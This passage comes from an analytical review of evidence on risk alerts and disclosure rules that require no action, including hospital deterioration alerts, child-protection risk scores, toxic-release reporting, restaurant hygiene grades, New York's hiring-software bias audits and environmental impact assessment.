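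Again there was little difference. In the group with visible alerts, 17.8% of patients went to intensive care and 7.3% died, compared with 18.2% and 7.7% in the other group. The average stay was shorter with alerts, at 8.4 days against 9.4. That difference was statistically significant, but length of stay was one of several secondary outcomes, so the result may be due to chance.

A nurse had to visit the patient, but no treatment was required. After assessing the patient, the nurse could decide with the doctors to leave care as it was, check vital signs more often or arrange a transfer. Treatment was similar in both groups. Rapid response nurses phoned the patient's own doctors in 29% of cases with visible alerts and 20% of cases without, and staff started oxygen monitoring in 7% and 2% respectively. Fewer patients in the alert group got new antibiotics (32% against 42%).

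Ward staff may already have known about many of these patients. They could call the rapid response team themselves, and on the trial's wards those calls had risen from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012. Kollef and colleagues think this made it harder to show a benefit.

The trial was also too small to rule out an important effect on survival. Its confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 49% fall to a 76% rise. The main outcome, transfers to intensive care, is hard to interpret because a working alert system may increase transfers by leading doctors to move patients earlier.

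Later trials have not settled the matter. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration outside intensive care. For systems based on predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times as high as with standard care, but the plausible range was 0.61 to 2.31. The reviewers had very low confidence in this estimate and in all their other main comparisons. Three trials of wider programmes, which linked warning signs to an emergency response, found no clear reduction in cardiac arrests (pooled odds ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.77 to 1.14), though a reduction of up to about a fifth is still possible.

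The best-known favourable result from an alert with a stronger response comes from Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California. In 2020 Escobar and co-authors reported on an alert introduced at Kaiser's hospitals one after another. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed each alert before contacting the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assessed the patient and followed a set workflow with the doctor. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the risk of dying within 30 days was about 16% lower at hospitals already using the system than at those still waiting for it. The remote nurses may have mattered as much as the workflow, because they kept some false alarms from reaching the wards. The study was not randomised, however, and the hospitals may have been improving in other ways at the same time.

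### A coloured score that may have saved lives

One randomised trial found fewer deaths with CONCERN, a system that comes close to providing only information. Nurses tend to check more often on patients they are uneasy about. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN calculates an hourly risk score from how often and when nurses assess each patient. Clinicians see the result as green, yellow or red, according to a summary of the trial by Liu.

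*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains this design. Nurses write their worries into comments in the electronic record, but their colleagues rarely read them. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a worrying value in red or clip a coloured note to the front. CONCERN was meant to restore such signals and make the whole team more aware of patients at risk. Its developers present it as support for clinical decisions, and a red score does not appear to have required any action.

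*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) set out the plan for a cluster-randomised trial. The trial covered about 61,000 hospital stays, and its results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The researchers initially estimated that patients whose care teams could see the score had a 36% lower risk of death and 11% shorter stays. More of these patients had unplanned transfers to intensive care, which fits the idea that doctors noticed trouble earlier and moved them in time.

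In a 2026 correction to the trial, Yin and colleagues report a reduction in length of stay of only 4% (confidence interval 1% to 7%). They still describe the risk of death as lower but don't say by how much. An effect on deaths as large as the original estimate would be remarkable for a coloured indicator on a screen, and hospitals should probably wait for a second trial before counting on it.

If the result holds up, risk information can change outcomes even when nobody is required to act on it. CONCERN could plausibly have succeeded where the pager in St. Louis failed for several reasons. Doctors may have learned from it that the nurse was worried, whereas the St. Louis alert relied mostly on vital signs that staff had already recorded. The whole team could see the score, so acting on it did not depend on one nurse's phone call. These teams also had something useful to do for many of the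 patients, unlike the doctors who received kidney alerts.

A trial of a similar risk display, called CoMET, could have tested this explanation by comparing beds with the display switched on to beds without it. But Yin and colleagues report that clinicians tended to move the patients they thought were sickest into beds with the display, evidently because they found it useful. This biased the comparison, since having sicker patients in those beds would tend to make the display look harmful.

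## Risk scores for child-protection workers

Child-protection agencies, like hospital wards, receive more warnings than their staff can follow up. Every year, American agencies get about 4 million reports of suspected abuse or neglect, involving around a tenth of the country's children. For each report, somebody has to decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. An unnecessary investigation can be traumatic and takes time that another child may need, but if nobody investigates, abuse can continue, and some children die.

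*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether a risk score helps with this choice when workers are free to ignore it. The results are among the best evidence that information alone can reduce harm, although they are less certain than the headline figure suggests.

### An optional score in Colorado

The trial took place in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. They heard the caller's account, looked up the family's history and decided together whether to investigate. They investigated about 30% of reports.

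The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted the chance that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. That chance was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The score relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and left out the new allegation. A child with no history could therefore get a low score despite a clear report of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

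Workers could already look up nearly all the information that went into the score, so the score mainly saved them from having to find it and add it up. Managers encouraged workers to consult the score, but no score triggered an investigation, so it counts as "information only" among the four degrees of force.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. A computer randomised each household the first time it appeared, and children stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. When a team looked up a family in the control group, the screen showed no score. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

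Coding errors in the randomisation overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers dropped, and moved another 80 from the control group to the score group partway through. They also made large groups of siblings without a listed mother more likely to get a score, which the analysis adjusts for. The two groups had similar backgrounds and numbers of earlier hospital visits, so the errors probably did not affect the results much.

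### Effects on children's injuries

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child's first report. The people who recorded these outcomes had no part in the experiment, unlike the nurses in the psychiatric ward trials. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Hospital visits | Per 1,000 children without the score | Change with the score (confidence interval) |
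|---|---|---|
| High-priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −13% (−28% to +3%) |
| Injury | 166 | −21% (−43% to +2%) |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% (−36% to +13%) |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 79 | −44% (−88% to +2%) |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% (−82% to +12%) |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 12 | −16% (−71% to +40%) |

All six measures fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant on its own. The researchers combined the six into a harm index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score, a difference that is only just significant (interval −0.10 to −0.001). They had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not how to combine them. Most of the alternative methods gave similar results. The least favourable was a simple count of visits, which fell by 13%, a change that was not significant at the usual level.

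The estimated reduction in injuries has also shrunk, from 29% in the January 2025 version of Grimon and Mills's paper to 21% in the February 2026 version. An earlier abstract also gives 29%, for the same number of children. A 21% reduction would still be a large return on a tool that cost about $280,000 over two years, but the data are also compatible with almost no effect.

Most injuries are not caused by abuse, but a child who falls off a trampoline counts as much as one whose parent broke her arm. Accidents should be equally common in both groups, so they make a real effect harder to detect. A hospital diagnosis of maltreatment is the measure closest to abuse, but it is too rare to help, since there were only about 50 such visits in the whole trial.

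A few children also strongly influence the harm index. The score's clearest apparent benefit was that 60% fewer children were in the worst 1% of the index, a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance. That 1% is about 47 children, roughly 31 in the control group and 16 in the score group. The worst-off child was 29 standard deviations above average. One such child in a control group of about 2,100 raises the group's average by 0.014 standard deviations, more than a quarter of the estimated effect. When the researchers reshuffled the group labels many times, chance alone produced a difference this large about 4% of the time.

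The agency's own records show no clear benefit. About 61% of children in the control group had another report during the trial, and the score did not detectably change this rate. It also did not detectably change how many children went into foster care, but the trial was much too small to detect a plausible effect on foster care.

### Whether the teams followed the score

The teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the score, and in both groups high-scoring children were hardly more likely than low-scoring ones to get a visit. Any benefit from the score therefore didn't come from workers investigating more of the high-scoring children, which is the obvious way for it to help.

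Workers seem to have chosen different children for investigation when they had the score. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations, although this is only borderline significant. Investigators discovered injuries in 11% of the children they investigated, up from 6% without the score. Investigators didn't normally see the score, so this increase probably reflects which children they visited rather than how hard they looked.

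Grimon and Mills think that the score freed workers to concentrate on the new allegation. Notes from team meetings offer some support for this. With the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share with words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those with notes that expressed uncertainty or discussions longer than 15 minutes.

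These are small changes in wording, and the meetings were not detectably shorter. If the score saved time on searching, the teams presumably spent that time on something else, but nobody measured how they divided it. Any prompt to think about family history might also have worked, and the researchers can't rule this out because no group got a reminder without a number.

The explanation also works only if the investigations were very effective. Children whom the teams chose not to investigate made up about 70% of the sample, so their improvement accounts for 0.7 × 0.06, or about 0.04, of the 0.05 overall reduction. If this came from moving riskier children into the investigated group, that group should have fared worse unless the investigations protected them. It did no worse, so the investigations would have to have removed nearly all of the extra risk. That would be a large effect for a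 process that leads to foster care within 90 days for only 3% of children and often ends without services. Given the margins of error, the true effect on harm could be smaller than the estimate, in which case the investigations would not need to have been as effective.

### Racial gaps

The Colorado score may have narrowed the gap between Black children and other children, whereas a recommendation based on a risk score in Kentucky widened the gap between Black and white defendants. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, according to the regression table (the text of the paper gives 60 points). The gap nearly disappeared when teams had the score. A low score may have made workers reconsider a suspicion that the family's record didn't support.

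However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The estimated narrowing of 40 points has a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 75. The change was not statistically significant under Grimon and Mills's preregistered method, which uses the full 1–20 score instead of splitting it at the median. Gaps in the harm index also appeared to shrink for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

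### Evidence from other counties

A second randomised trial also found benefits from an optional score, but the workers responded differently. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case records and remained free to make their own decisions. Children with the highest scores got more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

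Supervisors in Northampton acted on high scores, whereas the Colorado teams apparently used theirs to start discussions. The outcomes don't fully match either, since Colorado had no detectable fall in repeat reports. Some of Northampton's fall in repeat reports could be a direct result of the placements, because nobody can report parents for mistreating a child at home while the child lives elsewhere. Together, the two trials make it more likely that an optional score can help, but they do not confirm the fall in injuries.

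Other evidence is less encouraging. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023 in a large western county, where a technical limitation let teams see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. With the score, teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the investigated ones to a less intrusive track. The score had no effect on decisions about higher-risk children, and its other effects faded over time, as they had in Kentucky and Virginia. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so an interest in a favourable result can't easily explain these modest findings.

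Grimon and Mills also mention a trial of a similar tool at another agency, by Fitzpatrick and co-authors, which found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. That trial could not detect effects on children because of disruption from COVID-19 and a different method of randomising. The Colorado study is therefore still the only one of these to report fewer injuries. As with the CONCERN trial of a coloured score in hospitals, a second trial measuring the same outcome would be more useful than further analysis of the first.

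### A default in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gives its score more weight in the decision to investigate. Its Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, also scores families from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the original version predicted the chance of foster care and the chance of another report, and showed workers the higher score. If any child's foster-care score reached 18, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval, so this is a default with override.

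The county later removed its prediction of whether another report would follow. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department explains that a high score on that prediction could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. This ambiguity matters more when a score triggers an investigation than when a team only discusses it.

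Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports that workers now need a supervisor's approval to drop a high-risk report but can investigate a low-risk one without it. The policy therefore does more to prevent workers from missing a child in danger than to prevent unnecessary visits to families.

The county commissioned two independent evaluations. The first, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), accuracy improved. But the same agency decides whether to take further action, and a child whom nobody reports again may still be unsafe.

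The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), examined a newer version of the tool over a longer period. It compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 reported before the county had any tool. The share investigated rose by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely among children the tool flagged as high-risk. Unlike in Colorado, the score clearly influenced which children were investigated, as one would expect from a default.

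The share of investigated children whom the county removed from home within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points. It also fell by 1.5 points in a separate class of reports where the tool played no part in the decision. The tool might therefore explain at most the difference, 1.2 points. Removal is the agency's choice, so a fall could mean that children were safer or that staff had become more reluctant to remove them. Racial differences generally narrowed, though some widened.

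Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of policy changes made at the same time, or say what would have happened without COVID-19. The two periods were more than three years apart. The evaluation is decent evidence that the default changed who got investigated, but weak evidence that it protected children.

### When the score is wrong

An error in the Allegheny software created an unplanned test of workers' discretion. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could treat a family as having no record of something when it had one. Most displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but some errors moved a family across the threshold for a "mandatory" investigation.

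De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers did. Workers moved towards the tool's advice after its introduction, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Workers had heard the caller's account and could open the records themselves, so they had a fair chance of noticing that a score didn't fit the family.

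The study treats the recalculated score as correct, so it shows that workers can compensate for bad data, but not that they can tell when a correctly calculated score is misleading about a family. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied were poor at that. Child-protection workers may do better because the caller has just given them information that the formula doesn't use.

Grimon and Mills used their data to estimate what mandatory investigations at the highest scores would have added in Colorado. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when the teams did not have the score, and only 0.1 when they did. A mandate would therefore have added little, although this comparison rests on a small group and is only borderline significant. It would add more in an agency whose workers ignored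 the score.

They also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm alone had chosen which families to investigate, with the same number of investigations. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would have done no better than they did with teams that could see the score, and the agency would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families.

When workers must investigate high scores, they can still choose to investigate a family with a low one. This matters when a database error hides a parent's record and produces a low score, because the child then depends on a worker doubting the score and investigating anyway. A rule that also closed low-scoring cases automatically would remove that protection. If the error instead makes a safe family look dangerous, the supervisor can spare the family a visit by cancelling the investigation.

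## Risks disclosed to the public: toxic releases, restaurant grades and hiring audits

Child-protection workers who saw a high score could send an investigator, but people who live next to a chemical plant can't reduce its emissions, and job applicants can't fix the software that ranks them. A law that requires an organisation to publish a risk but not to reduce it therefore depends on outsiders to react. Customers may go elsewhere, investors may sell their shares, neighbours may protest and regulators may ask questions. If managers expect these reactions to cost more than fixing the problem, they have a reason to fix it.

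Suppose a factory could remove a hazard for $3 million. The hazard costs its neighbours $10 million but costs the factory only $1 million, so the factory leaves it alone. A new law makes the factory publish the risk, and the factory would lose another $5 million in business if the public noticed. If the chance of the public noticing is 50%, leaving the hazard in place has an expected cost to the factory of $3.5 million, so the factory removes it. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost is $2 million, so the factory still leaves the hazard in place.

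The factory may also find a cheaper option. For $1 million, it might be able to measure the hazard in a more flattering way or hire lawyers to argue that the law doesn't cover it. Its total cost is then $2 million, no matter how angry the true figure would have made people. In that case, more public pressure leads to more flattering reporting but doesn't reduce the harm.

### Toxic releases

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the chemicals that industrial plants release into the air, water and land. Plants that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report their releases every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The reporting law doesn't require them to reduce these releases, although other laws limit some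 of them.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA published the first figures. This is a small loss for a large manufacturer. Share prices respond only to surprises, so the fall probably reflects how much worse the figures were than investors had assumed, and how much they expected lawsuits, clean-ups and new rules to cost. Some of the pressure from investors may therefore have depended on what they expected courts and regulators to do.

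In *Information as Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures came out went on to reduce their reported emissions more than others in their industry. Pressure from investors could explain this. But a company with surprisingly bad figures may also have had an unusually bad year, or may have had cheap improvements left to make. In either case, its emissions could have fallen faster than its competitors' without pressure from investors.

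For the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout, reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Supporters of disclosure often cite this fall, but it is hard to say how much of it disclosure caused. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, an international treaty phased out several solvents that damage the ozone layer, and the EPA asked companies to make voluntary cuts in 17 high-priority chemicals. The register covered the whole country from the start, so researchers have no comparison group of similar plants that did not have to disclose.

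Reported releases also fell by more than actual releases did. Plants can estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure without any change in emissions. Plants can also stop reporting a chemical once their use of it falls below a threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a plant uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent, of which it releases 5,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and its releases to 4,900, it no longer has to report, and the register shows a drop of 5,000 pounds when releases fell by only 100. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, calculated that effects of this kind could explain up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

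De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the register with the EPA's own air monitors. When companies reported large drops, the monitors did not always show matching falls. The reported numbers for lead and nitric acid also had an unnatural pattern of first digits, which can be a sign of made-up figures. Disclosure probably led some plants to pollute less, since managers had new figures to explain to shareholders and neighbours. The size of that effect is unknown, but the headline fall certainly overstates it.

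### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a letter grade after each hygiene inspection. At first, restaurants had to display the card only in areas the county governed directly. Each of the county's 88 cities decided separately whether to require display, and most of the large ones required it within a year.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that after the change, inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Disclosure seemed to have worked at every stage, and the case became a leading example for the "action cycle" that Weil and colleagues describe. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades afterwards. Officials or commentators cited the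 illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, identified.

Ho and colleagues found the problem while preparing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They had believed the 20% figure and wanted to use hospital admissions as their main outcome. But admissions for food-borne illness are so rare and erratic that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected hospital records back to 1983 and salmonella reports back to 1964.

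The original study covered only 1995 to 1999. Longer records show that Southern California had just been through one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which seems to have come mainly from a single egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell across the region, including in counties that made no change to restaurant grading. Neighbouring Orange County has not graded restaurants in modern times.

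| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County (grades from 1998) | Orange County (no grades) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the year that Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades, its salmonella rate fell by 20% and Orange County's fell by 41%. Northern California had largely escaped the earlier salmonella outbreak linked to eggs, so its rate had no similar fall. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state therefore made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of restaurant grades.

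Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a placebo test, which applies a method where the true effect should be zero. They ran Jin and Leslie's model on the Southern Californian counties outside Los Angeles, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The model produced reductions of 24–27%, the same as when they ran it on Los Angeles with their own data.

Jin and Leslie's model also assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when in fact one was falling and the other rising. They had used the other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison group to remove any general change in hospital admissions. Simulations suggested that the faulty assumption would produce a false positive at least 22% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. Correcting it shrinks the estimated effect of mandatory grades from 27% to 18%, which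 is still statistically significant when Los Angeles is compared with all of California. The estimate disappears only when the comparison is with Southern California, or when the analysis includes campylobacter, the other main cause of bacterial food poisoning.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, stood by their conclusion. They agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly larger than in the rest of Southern California, but pointed out that it was large compared with the centre and north of the state. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, report that Jin and Leslie also accepted that results from the corrected equation were more trustworthy. Jin and Leslie attributed the regional pattern to the benefits of grading spilling over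 into neighbouring counties.

The outbreak is a much better explanation than spillover from Los Angeles, though some spillover is possible, since a restaurant chain might clean up all its branches at once. To explain the results, spillover would have to be remarkably strong and fast. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles. Inspectors visited Los Angeles County's more than 20,000 restaurants once or twice a year, so the cards took months to reach every window. The benefits should have built up gradually and appeared in Los Angeles first. Instead, the model shows an effect of the same size throughout the region in the first quarter of 1998. Handan-Nader and Ho also added just two earlier years of data, 1993 and 1994, and found that Los Angeles had not followed the same trend as Northern California even before the grades.

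This leaves an imprecise null result. With Southern California as the comparison group, the corrected estimate for mandatory grades is zero, and the confidence interval runs from an 18% reduction in admissions to a 22% increase. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader noted that the sounder designs could not detect even substantial effects. They also did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so the early steps of the action cycle may well have worked in Los Angeles.

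Other favourable studies do little to settle the matter. Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005) reported a 13% fall in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles in the first year of grading, but Ho and colleagues found the same faults in that analysis. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a more recent study with a positive result, and reports that 35% more New York restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. Kitchens may have become cleaner, but inspectors may also have graded more leniently because they know a B can hurt a business.

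### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks applicants for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants that software will assess them. Unlike restaurants, employers have a good deal of freedom to decide whether the law covers them.

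The audit calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. In federal discrimination cases, a ratio under 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software scores 0.5 can publish the audit and keep using the software without violating it, though the employer may still face liability under federal law.

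*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether applicants could find these audits. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes at a time. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

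The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Software falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The law can therefore cover one company but not another that uses the same product, depending on how each describes its own decisions. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer uses no such software, considers itself exempt or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

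The published audits look suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then took it down for reasons the researchers could not establish.

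An employer with a bad audit has a strong incentive not to publish it. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and the city has to notice the violation first. Publishing a low ratio gives federal regulators and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case that could cost far more. Employers are therefore less willing to disclose because of the threat of an outside reaction, which is supposed to make disclosure work. Like the factory with its $1 million lawyers, they may find it cheaper to stay outside the law's scope than to fix the software.

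Enforcement did little to change this. The law relies on complaints, but applicants who never receive a notice don't know that software assessed them, so they have no reason to complain. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews.

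*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports figures from the State Comptroller's audit. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The city received two complaints in two years, and only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls to report a problem reached the right place. The city has since promised improvements. Better reviews could catch employers that plainly fall under the law, but they would do less about employers that have described their hiring practices in a way that puts them outside it.

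The law may still have done some good inside companies. One employer told Wright and co-authors that it had stopped using such software for New York jobs to comply. The researchers think the law's main benefit may come from making employers discuss what their tools do. But abandoning the software reduces discrimination only if the recruiters who replace it are less biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that.

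### What an outside audience needs

Outsiders can put pressure on the worst performers only if they can identify them, which requires consistent scoring. Restaurant scores are often inconsistent. The Los Angeles Times' *The ABCs of restaurant grades* describes a study of 190 inspectors in Tennessee, each with at least 100 inspections. One inspector's scores averaged 92 out of 100, equivalent to an A, while another's averaged 69, a D. A restaurant's grade could depend as much on the inspector as on the state of its kitchen. The Transparency Policy Project cites earlier research by Ho that found inconsistent scoring in New York and grade inflation in San Diego. Grades don't help people choose a restaurant if nearly every restaurant gets an A.

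A total in pounds from the Toxics Release Inventory counts a mild irritant and a potent carcinogen equally, so a plant can improve its total by switching to a smaller quantity of a more toxic chemical. In New York, employers may pool their data with other users of the same hiring software, so an audit can reflect the software's average performance more than its effect at one company. Employers may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The published audits omitted about a fifth of all impact ratios for this reason, many of them for indigenous applicants. The test results that AI developers publish are similarly hard to compare if each developer chooses its own tests.

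Even a good measure has no effect if people don't see it while they are choosing. Los Angeles inspectors were already scoring restaurants before 1998, but customers began to respond only once the results were displayed. Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, which reports that putting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%, although the alert did not change the underlying score. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests that some of them improved their hygiene. The study measured intentions and inspection results, so it doesn't show whether fewer people fell ill.

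Applicants in New York had no such help. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 pages without finding a notice and 19 without finding an audit. Employers had put the documents in website footers, drop-down menus and lists of legal disclaimers, and applicants who need an income are unlikely to search for half an hour before each application. None of the audits explained the numbers well enough for an applicant to base a decision on them.

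People who see and understand a warning also need an alternative. A diner who sees a C can usually eat across the street easily. Moving away from a chemical plant is expensive, and the people who live closest to one often can't afford it, so the pressure on polluters has to come from investors, courts and regulators. Job applicants are probably in the weakest position. Employers have to offer a human review only where another law requires it, such as for a disability, so most applicants can avoid the software only by giving up on the job. Even where applicants can ask for a human reviewer, nobody has to disclose how biased the human reviewers are, so someone who avoids software with an impact ratio of 0.85 may end up with a more biased recruiter, whose ratio would be 0.6.

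## Environmental impact assessment: a duty to study without a duty to choose the safer option

Environmental impact assessment takes place before a project such as a dam or road is built, and its first reader is the body that decides whether to go ahead. Hygiene grades and bias audits, by contrast, describe something that already exists, and outsiders have to react before anything improves. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) introduced environmental impact assessment in 1970. By 2004 more than 100 countries had adopted it, according to *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004). NEPA requires a federal agency to study the damage a project may do and publish its findings, but the agency may then approve even the most damaging version.

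### What the agency must do

NEPA applies when a federal agency builds, funds or issues a permit for a project. If the project would significantly affect the environment, the agency must first write an environmental impact statement that covers the expected effects, unavoidable harms, alternatives and any resources the project would permanently use up. The agency asks other agencies and the public to comment on a draft, and responds in the final version. When it is unclear whether the effects would be significant, the agency can write a shorter environmental assessment, and it can stop there if it finds that they would not be.

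The agency must do the study, but no finding obliges it to do anything. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which concerned a plan for a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service's impact statement, which had almost 150 pages and 12 appendices, compared five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and 10,500 skiers at a time. The Forest Service estimated that building in the valley below could shrink the local mule deer herd by 15%. The state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50%, in an area with more than 30,000 deer. The Forest Service reported both estimates and approved the second-largest option, for 8,200 skiers, while telling its staff to work out some protective measures with local officials.

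The county and the state controlled most of the measures that could have protected the deer, such as zoning to keep houses off their winter range. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a finished plan for reducing the harm before it could issue the permit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the agency had to discuss such measures in reasonable detail but didn't have to adopt any, and could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd.

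Some other environmental laws do require action. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies from doing anything likely to jeopardise an endangered species. A transport law allows a road through a public park only if there is no "prudent and feasible alternative". Neither law protected the mule deer, which were not endangered and did not live in a public park.

### How closely courts check the study

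An agency that skimps on its study risks a lawsuit, and a court can cancel the approval until the agency has done the study properly. In May 2025 the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* made these lawsuits harder to win. The case concerned a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long, but an appeals court found that it didn't adequately cover the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage.

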